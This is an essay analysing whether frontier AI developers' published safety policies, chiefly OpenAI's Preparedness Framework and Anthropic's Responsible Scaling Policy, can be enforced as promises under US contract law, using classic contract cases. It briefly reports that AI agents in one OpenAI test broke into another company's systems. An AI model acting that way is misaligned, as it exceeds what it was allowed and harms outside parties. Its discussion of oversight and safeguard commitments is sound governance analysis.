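# Can a published AI safety policy be enforced as a promise? Unilateral contract and promissory estoppel

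## What a safety policy is and how the law makes a promise binding

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety policies that describe how they will test a new model for dangerous abilities, what protections they will put around it, and when they will hold it back. These policies have various names, such as "safety framework" and "responsible scaling policy". In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes of models that could help someone cause mass harm: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards".

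Suppose OpenAI then deploys one without them. An engineer who took a job there because of that sentence might feel cheated, and so might a paying customer, a researcher who gave the company free help, or a government that held off regulating. Whether any of them could sue over that sentence depends on contract law, and the answer isn't obvious.

Under US law, a published safety policy might be enforced as a promise in two main ways. One is as a unilateral contract, in which a person accepts an offer by doing what it asks. The other is through promissory estoppel, under which a promise can bind because someone relied on it. Contract law is mostly state law, and California's matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are both headquartered there.

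### What the policies contain

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of the policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that signed in Seoul but published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

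Most of the policies have an if-then structure. The developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a model could do severe damage, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It runs evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, the developer applies safeguards, and if the safeguards are not good enough, it holds the model back. METR sorted the contents of the twelve policies into nine elements:

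| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access | 12 |
| Accountability, through internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to run evaluations | 9 |
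| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies' policies describe how the company would change them. By METR's count, nine also include conditions under which the company would not deploy a model, which are the terms most worth suing over. The policies of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA include no such conditions.

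OpenAI's policy, for example, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate there.

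The procedure starts with automated tests. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. The group then assesses a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

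### Who interprets and changes them

The company that writes a safety policy is also its official interpreter, whereas the parties to a contract have opposed interests and can take a disagreement about its meaning to a judge. Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model. The same group assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and nearly everything in the policy depends on that standard. OpenAI also kept the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

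OpenAI used this arrangement in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced that the company's coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had already paused some training for two weeks, after AI agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also said that it "will evolve" the policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the company's safeguards sufficient for release.

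None of that is an admission of breach, and the delays were apparently costly. But to check whether OpenAI had kept its word about halting development, an outsider would need to know when Astra crossed the threshold and when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI determines both dates.

Amendment works much the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but that after rewriting its policy in April 2025 it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate precautions. OpenAI called the new policy "a living document", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same phrase. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, including a substantial rewrite in February 2026. A designated Anthropic officer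 makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". That officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

This flexibility is reasonable, because nobody knows which tests or safeguards will suit the models of two years from now, and a policy that no one could revise would probably be a bad one. But the flexibility also makes the document harder to treat as a commitment.

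### Why most promises do not bind

Most promises have no legal force. Someone who promises to help a friend move house and then doesn't show up has behaved badly, but no court will award the friend anything.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. It is not a statute, but American courts often follow it. It defines a promise as a statement of intention to act or to refrain from acting, made in a way that justifies the person addressed in understanding that the speaker has made a commitment. Lawyers call the speaker the promisor and the person addressed the promisee.

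To become an ordinary contract, a promise needs consideration. Under the Restatement's test, which Verkerke reprints in *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, the promisor must seek something in exchange for the promise, and the promisee must give it in exchange for the promise. What is exchanged can be an act, a decision not to act, or a promise in return. Verkerke quotes the legal scholar Stanley Henderson, who argued in 1969 that promises made without seeking anything in return are the least worthy of enforcement, because people may make them without the care they bring to a deal and because such promises are the least likely to do anything useful for the economy.

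The classic case is *Hamer v. Sidway*, which New York's highest court decided in 1891. In 1869, William Story promised his nephew $5,000 if he would give up drinking, tobacco, swearing, and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so, and his uncle agreed in a letter that he had earned the money, but kept it for him at interest and died without paying. The uncle's executor refused to pay, arguing that the nephew had given up nothing because he had only benefited from abstaining. The court disagreed because the nephew had a legal right to drink and smoke and had given it up in reliance on the promise. It would not inquire whether doing so had benefited anyone.

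The act requested in return for a promise can be very small. In Verkerke's next case, an Iowa movie theater advertised a $275 prize drawing in 1938 and then refused to pay a couple who had signed its register and were standing on the sidewalk outside when the name was called. The Iowa Supreme Court held that a promise like this was enforceable. But the promisor must have sought something in return, as the uncle sought abstinence and the theater sought a crowd.

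A contract also needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal complete enough that the other side only has to agree to it, and acceptance is agreement in whatever way the offer invites. If a homeowner and a painter agree on $2,000 for painting a fence in June, they have a bilateral contract. Each has made a promise, each promise is the consideration for the other, and both are bound before the work starts. If the homeowner instead puts up a poster offering $200 for the return of a lost dog, the result is a unilateral contract, in which only one side makes a promise. Nobody promises to look for the dog, and the finder accepts the offer by bringing it back.

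Unilateral contract is attractive to someone who wants to enforce a safety policy because it needs no signature or negotiation, and the promisor can address the offer to strangers. The difficulty is finding an act that the policy requests, as a reward offer requests the return of a lost dog. OpenAI writes that it wants the public, governments and its industry peers to be able to trust that it follows its policy. The company may well hope to gain that trust, but it is hard to describe trust as an act that OpenAI asked a particular person to perform in exchange for its safeguards.

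Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding even when nothing was given in exchange for it. The rule comes from section 90 of the Restatement, reproduced in full in *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* on H2O, an open collection of law casebooks. A promise is binding if the promisor should reasonably expect it to lead the promisee or a third person to act or refrain from acting, it does so, and injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it. The court may limit the remedy as justice requires.

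If the uncle had asked for nothing in return and the nephew had bought a farm expecting the $5,000, the nephew's lawyer would have relied on this rule. An engineer who turns down a better-paid job because of a developer's safety policy is in a similar position, since the developer may have had reason to expect that sacrifice even if it never asked for it.

### A broken promise and a lie

In court, a claim that a company broke its promise is separate from a claim that it misled the public, and a claimant can win one while losing the other. Press coverage often treats the two as one accusation.

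In a claim for a broken promise, the court compares what the promisor undertook with what it later did, and good faith is no defense. A claim for deception depends on whether the statement was false or misleading when the company made it. If OpenAI meant what it wrote in its policy in April 2025 and changed its mind a year later, the original statement was not a lie, though it may still have been a promise. A company can also deceive people without promising them anything, for example by falsely reporting that it tested a model.

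A promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never means to keep it, because courts treat a person's present intention as a fact that can be misstated. California's Civil Code expressly lists a promise made without any intention of performing it as a form of deceit. A policy can also become misleading later, if a company stops following it without saying so and leaves it on its website for new customers to find.

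Whether a claim rests on a promise or on deception also affects who can sue. A claim on a promise belongs to the promisee or to a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract whom its parties meant to benefit. Public authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can also sue over deception, without showing that anyone promised them anything.

A dispute in September 2026 fitted neither description. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking that law. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements. In it, the company said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of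 human control. It then released several models, including Astra, without publishing any tiers. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the law.

The watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking a statute, since California now requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In a contract case on the same facts, a claimant would have to show that OpenAI promised them in particular that it would assign tiers, and that they gave something for the promise or relied on it. In a deception case, the claimant would have to show that OpenAI never meant to assign tiers, or that the document misrepresented what the company was doing.

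### Five questions for a claim on the promise

Anyone who sues on a safety policy as a promise has to get past five questions.

1. Is it a promise at all? "We won't deploy" sounds like one. A goal, a forecast or a description of current practice does not, and most policies mix all of these, sometimes within a paragraph.
2. To whom did the developer make it? A statement addressed to the whole world may give rights to anyone who answers it, as the poster about the dog does, or it may give rights to nobody in particular.
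3. Did that person accept the promise or rely on it? Reading a policy and approving of it is neither. The claimant has to point to something they did or gave up because of it.
4. Could the developer change it? If the company amended the text before it released the model, there may be no broken promise left to sue on, unless someone had already acquired a right under the older version.
5. What would a court order? Usually money. Expectation damages put the claimant where performance would have put them, and reliance damages put them back where they were before they relied. An engineer can at least add up lost salary. A member of the public who wanted the model kept off the market has no obvious sum to claim, and would have to persuade a judge to order the developer to withdraw it, when courts seldom compel anyone to perform a contract if money will do.

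## When the wording of a policy amounts to a promise

OpenAI's sentence "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" is worded like a promise, but US courts also consider how a reasonable person in the reader's place would understand the words and what the rest of the document says. In a 2009 case about factory inspections, a federal appeals court found that a sentence about what Wal-Mart "will" do was not a promise.

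### The test in section 2 of the Restatement

Courts usually start from the definition of a promise in section 2 of the Restatement. The speaker must reasonably appear to intend to act, or refrain from acting, in a specified way, and the other person must have good reason to see a commitment. The speaker's private intentions don't matter, so if a chief executive regards the company's safety policy as aspirational but publishes sentences that a sensible engineer would read as commitments, the company has made promises.

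Suppose a developer writes about filters that block questions on nerve agents. "We will run these filters on every model we release" is a promise. "We plan to run them" reports a present intention, which the developer may change. "We expect them to block nearly all such questions" is a prediction, "our goal is to block all of them" states an aim, and "we run them on all our current models" describes a practice. If that last statement is false, the developer may have deceived someone, but it hasn't promised to run the filters on future models.

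A court may find both a promise and a prediction in the same conversation. In *Hawkins v. McGee*, which New Hampshire's highest court decided in 1929, a surgeon told a father that his son would spend three or four days in the hospital, and also guaranteed a "hundred per cent" good hand. Neither statement came true. The court treated the remark about the hospital stay as a prediction that nobody could sue on, but it let a jury decide whether the guarantee was a promise, partly because of evidence that the surgeon had pressed the family for the chance to operate. A speaker's reasons for making a statement can therefore affect whether it counts as a promise or a prediction.

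Courts also disregard puffery, meaning praise too vague to check, and have often treated online platforms' general statements about safety as puffery. An express disclaimer, such as a statement that the document creates no legal rights, usually defeats a claim based on the document, because the company has told readers not to take the text as a commitment.

Anthropic's description of its policy as "voluntary" is weaker than a disclaimer. It means that nobody forced Anthropic to adopt the policy. Most promises are voluntary in that sense, including the uncle's promise that the court enforced in *Hamer v. Sidway*.

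### Vague promises and illusory ones

Under section 33 of the Restatement, the terms of a promise must be certain enough for a court to tell whether the promisor broke it and what remedy to give. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court refused to enforce an architect's promise to pay a draftsman a "fair share" of the profits, because nobody could say how much was fair. A promise of "adequate" safeguards may be unenforceable for the same reason.

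Some clauses in safety policies are definite, though. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. On its policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found that the latest round of evaluations had been three days late. A judge would easily have found a breach there, though damages would have been harder to prove. The version Anthropic adopted that month extended the interval to six months.

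An illusory promise commits the speaker to nothing, however clear its wording, because the speaker may choose whether to perform. The textbook case is *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), in which a creditor agreed, in effect, not to collect on a note until he wanted his money. New York's highest court found that he had promised nothing, since he was free to demand payment the next day.

The official commentary on section 2 treats statements of intention the same way, because nobody has good reason to expect performance if the speaker keeps an option to change the intention. Read strictly, that would exclude the safety policies of all twelve developers that METR surveyed, since each describes how it would amend its policy. But an amendment procedure like Anthropic's, which requires board approval and publication, limits how the company can change its mind. A claimant could argue that Anthropic has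 at least promised to follow each version until it publishes the next one. That promise is limited, but a company that quietly ignored its own policy would break it. Whether an amendment can take away rights that existing staff have already earned is a separate question.

California courts also enforce many promises that look illusory. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer agreed to purchase land for a shopping center, subject to leases "satisfactory" to the buyer. The owner backed out and argued that the buyer had promised nothing, since a buyer can always claim to be dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court disagreed because the buyer had to judge the leases in good faith, which it considered enough of a constraint.

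A developer that promises safeguards it judges sufficient is probably in the same position. It must not pretend to find them sufficient, but a claimant would have to prove that it was pretending, which is much harder than proving that the safeguards were bad.

### *Doe v. Wal-Mart*

In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct, "Standards for Suppliers", and put it into its contracts with foreign suppliers. The suppliers had to follow local law and industry standards, including those on pay, hours, forced labor and child labor. Under the heading "Right of Inspection", the code stated that Wal-Mart or someone it chose "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory visits, to put the standards into practice and check that suppliers met them. A supplier that broke the standards or refused an inspection could lose its orders and all further business with Wal-Mart.

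Workers at suppliers' factories in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in California in 2005, alleging that it knew of frequent violations and did not monitor the factories properly. By their account, only 8 percent of audits in 2004 were unannounced, workers were often coached on how to answer auditors, and inspectors were pressured to write good reports. They also alleged that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the standards.

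In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009), the trial court dismissed the workers' case before hearing any evidence, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed. At that stage the judges had to assume that the workers' factual allegations were true, so the contract claim failed because of the contract's wording.

The workers' main argument was that Wal-Mart had promised its suppliers to monitor them, and that the workers could enforce this promise as third-party beneficiaries. Judge Ronald Gould, writing for the court, answered that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to do so. The heading referred to a right, and the paragraph set out consequences for a supplier that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to monitor. The workers also tried to rely on the suppliers' promises to Wal-Mart of decent conditions, but a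 third-party beneficiary can sue only the party that made the promise, so these promises gave the workers no claim against Wal-Mart.

The finding that Wal-Mart had made no promise also weakened the workers' other claims. They argued that Wal-Mart had undertaken to protect them and had done it carelessly. The court replied that Wal-Mart had undertaken nothing, so any inspections it carried out were gratuitous and created no duty. It also rejected the arguments that Wal-Mart was the workers' joint employer and had profited unjustly at their expense.

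An obvious objection to the decision is that companies ordinarily commit themselves by writing "will", and a company that only wants a right to inspect has no need to say that it will use it. Even Adams, a drafting expert who accepted the result, thought the verb was wrong. In *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language*, Adams thought it would have been odd for suppliers to want Wal-Mart to owe them a duty to inspect them, and "will undertake" sounded to Adams like a ground rule about future events. Adams would have used "may", and another commentator, D.C. Toedt, preferred "reserves the right to". If the sentence needed a different verb to express what the court found in it, the workers had a fair point about "will".

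The case helps claimants against AI developers in one respect and hurts them in another. Wal-Mart's sentence appeared in a document meant to control suppliers, whereas a developer's safety policy is mainly about its own conduct. A court could not easily read "we will delay deployment" as reserving a right to delay, because a developer already has that right. Judge Gould's point about consequences is a bigger problem for claimants. Anthropic's policy provides for an internal investigation when staff report that the company has broken it, and for notice to the board in serious cases, but it gives outsiders no remedy.

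### Anthropic's pause commitment and its replacement

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy contained something close to an outright promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. That language fits section 2 well because Anthropic named the conduct it would avoid and used the word "commitment".

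The commitment was more definite for less dangerous models. Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with higher levels for more capable models. It explained in its announcement of version 3.0, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026), that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but had intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. A court could have compared a model's protections with the ASL-3 list, but it would have had very little to compare them with for the most dangerous future models, where a pause would matter most.

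The policy also had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it widened. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate the risk.

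People still disagree about how strong the pause commitment was. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". Courts look to a reasonable reader's impression (section 2), which helps a claimant. But they expect that reader to read the whole document, including the footnote with the exception. The old text was probably a conditional promise, and Anthropic could have claimed fairly easily to meet the condition.

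In February 2026 Anthropic removed it. The company, which argued that pausing alone could leave the field to less careful rivals, split its old commitments into plans that it would follow regardless of others and recommendations for the whole industry. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed five weeks later with minor changes, it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That sentence all but rules out a promise. Much of the rest of the history consists of smaller adjustments:

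| Version | In force from | A main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Six months between evaluations instead of three; wider competitor exception |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
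| 3.0 | February 2026 | Public goals, regular risk reports and industry recommendations in place of the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trust may request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
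| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of these changes gave outsiders more oversight, and Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place. But none of the later versions restored a general promise to pause.

### Reading the current clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains dozens of sentences with "we will", but they vary widely in how firmly they commit the company. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets that it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One former target, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), began with "We will establish" and concerned an internal method for finding ways around its safety filters. Anthropic said it had "moderate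 confidence" of success. It met the target in October 2026, nearly three months early, but a reader who had seen both passages could not have taken the "will" as a promise.

The table sorts that former target and nine current statements using the test in section 2. The classifications are judgment calls, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Developer | Clause, in short | Best reading | Reason |
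|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will publish a risk report every three to six months | Promise | Anyone can check the act and the deadline |
| Anthropic | Will not use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public | Promise | It names the conduct and the people it protects |
| Anthropic | Will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Promise | Existing protections give a baseline, though "equally robust" leaves room for argument |
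| Anthropic | Will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong safety case | Conditional promise | A firm verb, but the duty depends on Anthropic's view of its lead |
| OpenAI | Won't deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards | Conditional promise | A firm verb, but OpenAI decides when the safeguards suffice |
| OpenAI | Will halt development at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards | Conditional promise | A definite act, but OpenAI decides when it starts and ends |
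| Anthropic | Would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations | Intention | It could consider a pause and decide against one |
| Anthropic | Will establish a better method for finding ways around its filters | Intention (a goal) | Anthropic labeled it a goal and was unsure of success |
| Anthropic | Expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on basic chemical and biological weapons | Prediction | Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees |
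| Anthropic | Lists, in each risk report, the safeguards in place on a given date | Description | It concerns the present and can be false, but not broken |

The clearest promises are mostly about paperwork and procedure. Anthropic firmly promises to publish reports, brief its trust and record changes to the policy. Its language gets softer as the commitments come closer to holding back a product. This makes sense for the company, which controls when it publishes but not what future models will be able to do. As a result, the commitments that most people would want to enforce are not the most enforceable ones.

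When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it undertakes to keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can therefore meet this commitment by dropping the safeguard and reporting that it has done so, normally in a later report. It also writes that it "should make a strong attempt" to avoid lasting changes that significantly raise the risk, but that wording is hardly firmer. A claimant could mainly enforce the duty to report.

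It can be hard to tell whether a description of a procedure is a promise to follow it. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold happens only after an internal governance body approves the safety case. A reader could take this as a promise never to skip the approval, or as a description of a procedure that the company is free to change. Without firmer words such as "we commit to", a court could reasonably choose the second reading.

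### How judgment words and competitor exceptions change the result

If a policy contained the sentence "We will not release a model that can design a new nerve agent," an outsider with access to the model could test it and show that the developer had broken its word.

If the policy instead says "a model that we determine can design a new nerve agent", the developer breaks the promise only if it makes that finding and releases the model anyway, or if it avoids the finding in bad faith. If the policy also says "until our safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk", a claimant also has to show that the developer did not honestly think its safeguards were sufficient. The sentence still contains "will not", and under *Mattei* it is probably still a promise. But the dispute is now about the developer's state of mind, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

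The real clauses similarly depend on the company's own judgment. OpenAI's committee assesses whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Anthropic promises outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, and both conditions depend on Anthropic's own conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes, for instance, that its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

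An exception for competitors can leave a promise intact if it depends on an outside event. OpenAI's right to lower its safeguards depends on a rival releasing a comparably dangerous model. OpenAI doesn't control that, so the exception doesn't make its promise illusory. A court could also check whether OpenAI had announced the change, as its policy requires, without relying on OpenAI's judgment. Anthropic's old exception was looser because it also covered a rival that was "on track" to pass a threshold, which is a forecast.

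Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it might relax if competitors lagged, but now starts from lower ones that it will raise if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. In version 3.4, it promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only a "significant effort" to match it and states that it will not necessarily delay.

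This reversal would affect who has to prove what in court. A claimant normally has to prove that the condition for a duty has occurred, while a defendant normally has to prove any exception it relies on. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to explain why a competitor's conduct excused it from pausing, but under the new wording, a claimant would have to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

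A developer can also do more than it has promised. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for a planned sale of shares, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its cover refers to the company's "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which describes an attitude rather than a particular act. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

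A month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalize them over time. He also writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a statement of intention that depends on the company's own beliefs.

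On December 2, two days after news of the pause, Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy. Under that version, Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks caution requires it, and may resume except in situations where it has promised to delay.

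## Unilateral contract: a policy as an offer to the public

A clear promise in a safety policy becomes a contract only if someone accepts it. In a unilateral contract, people accept by doing what the promisor asked. A court looks for an offer that a reasonable reader would take seriously, an act that the offer requests, and a person who knew of the offer and did the act. The act must also supply consideration. The promisor may not learn who the other party is until that person brings a claim.

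With a safety policy, the requested act is usually the hardest of these to find.

### The smoke ball case

The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a hollow ball that puffed out powdered carbolic acid for the user to inhale. During an influenza epidemic in the early 1890s, it advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks according to the printed directions. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". Louisa Carlill used a ball as directed until she caught influenza. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), all three Court of Appeal judges decided that the company had to pay.

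The company's lawyers argued that the advertisement was a mere puff, and Lord Justice Lindley asked why, in that case, the company had mentioned the bank deposit. They argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen agreed, but said the company had made an offer to the whole world and a contract only with the people who came forward and met the condition. The lawyers also argued that Carlill had never told the company she was accepting. Bowen replied that if he advertised a reward for his lost dog, he would not expect the police to write to him accepting the offer before they started looking.

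Another objection was that the advertisement set no time limit, so a customer might claim £100 for a cold caught years later. Lindley preferred to read in a reasonable period, which he would have worked out by asking a chemist what was in the ball and a physician how long its effects should last. A claimant could ask a court to interpret "adequate" safeguards in the same way, with the help of security experts. But judges don't always fill such gaps, and in *Varney* an architect's promise of a "fair share" was unenforceable.

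The company argued that there was no consideration because it profited when people bought the ball and gained nothing when they used it. The judges found consideration both in the inconvenience of using the ball three times a day for two weeks, which Carlill had done at the company's request, and in the extra sales that wider use would bring. Bowen thought the advertisement asked people to use the ball, wherever they had got it, so someone who received one as a gift could presumably have claimed too. The same reasoning could help people who use a chatbot without paying.

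Bowen thought that an ordinary advertisement, such as one for books for sale or houses to let, only invites the public to make offers. The University of Minnesota Law Library's short summary, *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Co*, overstates what the case decided by treating an advertisement as an offer unless its wording indicates otherwise.

### Advertisements and the Pepsi jet

American courts start from the same presumption. Under the commentary on section 26 of the Restatement, an advertisement becomes an offer only if it contains some language of commitment or invites people to act without further communication. Otherwise, a shopkeeper who advertised coats but had only ten in stock would break a contract by turning away an eleventh buyer. In *Lefkowitz v. Great Minneapolis Surplus Store* (1957), a Minnesota shop advertised a rabbit-fur stole worth $139.50 for $1, "First Come First Served".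 The court held the shop to its offer because the advertisement left nothing to negotiate and limited how many people could accept.

*Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999) is the best-known American case in which a court held that an advertisement was not an offer. PepsiCo let customers exchange points for merchandise. They could collect the points from its drinks or buy extra ones for ten cents each. A television commercial showed a T-shirt for 75 points and a leather jacket for 1,450, and ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at school, over the words "7,000,000 Pepsi Points". John Leonard raised about $700,000, wrote "1 Harrier Jet" on the order form and sent it in with fifteen points from drinks and a check for the rest. PepsiCo rejected the order and returned the check.

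Judge Kimba Wood ruled for PepsiCo without a trial, in an opinion that *Contracts Class Simulation* (Mark, 2024) reprints. The commercial referred viewers to a catalog for the details, and the catalog didn't include a jet. Customers ordered by sending in a form, so Leonard had made the offer, and PepsiCo had rejected it.

Leonard relied on the smoke ball case, but Wood put it in a separate group of "prove me wrong" cases, in which someone offers a reward for a specific act. In another of these cases, an executive of a company that distributed punchboards, a gambling device, told a state commission that he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one. A former bartender found two, sued and won. Wood also held that no reasonable person would have taken the jet seriously. The federal appeals court affirmed for substantially the same reasons (opinion on FindLaw).

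Much of this reasoning does little to help AI developers. Nobody could mistake a safety policy for a joke. The worry about limited stock doesn't apply either, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model keeps its promise to everybody at once. A broken promise could bring an enormous number of claims. Lindley's response to that concern was "so much the worse for them", but he was considering claims of £100 each, and a judge might be less willing to take that view of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

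The lack of a request is a much better defense. PepsiCo at least urged viewers to drink Pepsi and collect points. OpenAI says it won't deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards, but it doesn't ask the reader to do anything.

### The travel agents' notice

An English case from 1995 is more useful to claimants because the document in it looked much like a safety policy. The Association of British Travel Agents (ABTA) ran a scheme to protect customers if one of its members went bankrupt, and members displayed a notice about it in their offices. ABTA wrote in the notice that it "seeks to arrange" for customers to continue with their bookings as far as possible and "ensures" that those already abroad can get home (Tan, 1995, *Abta contracts with travel agent's customer*).

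Emma Bowerman, a schoolgirl, and Stephen Wallace, a teacher, had booked a school skiing trip with an ABTA member that became insolvent. Another operator took over the trip and received a refund from ABTA, but it didn't cover what Bowerman and Wallace had paid for holiday insurance. They sued ABTA for that small sum. The trial judge held that the notice was not a contractual offer, and the Court of Appeal reversed by two to one.

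Lord Justice Waite, in the majority, called the notice a "bewildering miscellany" of information, promise, disclaimer and reassurance, and admitted that the case came down to impression. His was that an ordinary reader would think ABTA meant to be legally bound. He added that readers know organizations often say so when they want to avoid liability for public statements. Lord Justice Hobhouse emphasized that ABTA was offering to step in and deal directly with the customer at its own expense. ABTA could easily have written in the notice that it was making no promises, but it had obvious commercial reasons not to.

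Lord Justice Hirst dissented because he found the notice "descriptive rather than contractual". His view has some merit, since ABTA was explaining how its scheme worked, mostly in the present tense, and "seeks to arrange" is a cautious phrase. Counting the trial judge, the four judges who considered the notice split two to two.

The majority also had to find a request. The passages that Tan quotes do not ask anyone to book a holiday, but Hobhouse inferred a request to do so. A reader would understand that the protection applied only to people who chose to do business with an ABTA member, and ABTA existed partly to bring its members business. The notice also hung in the office where people decided whether to book.

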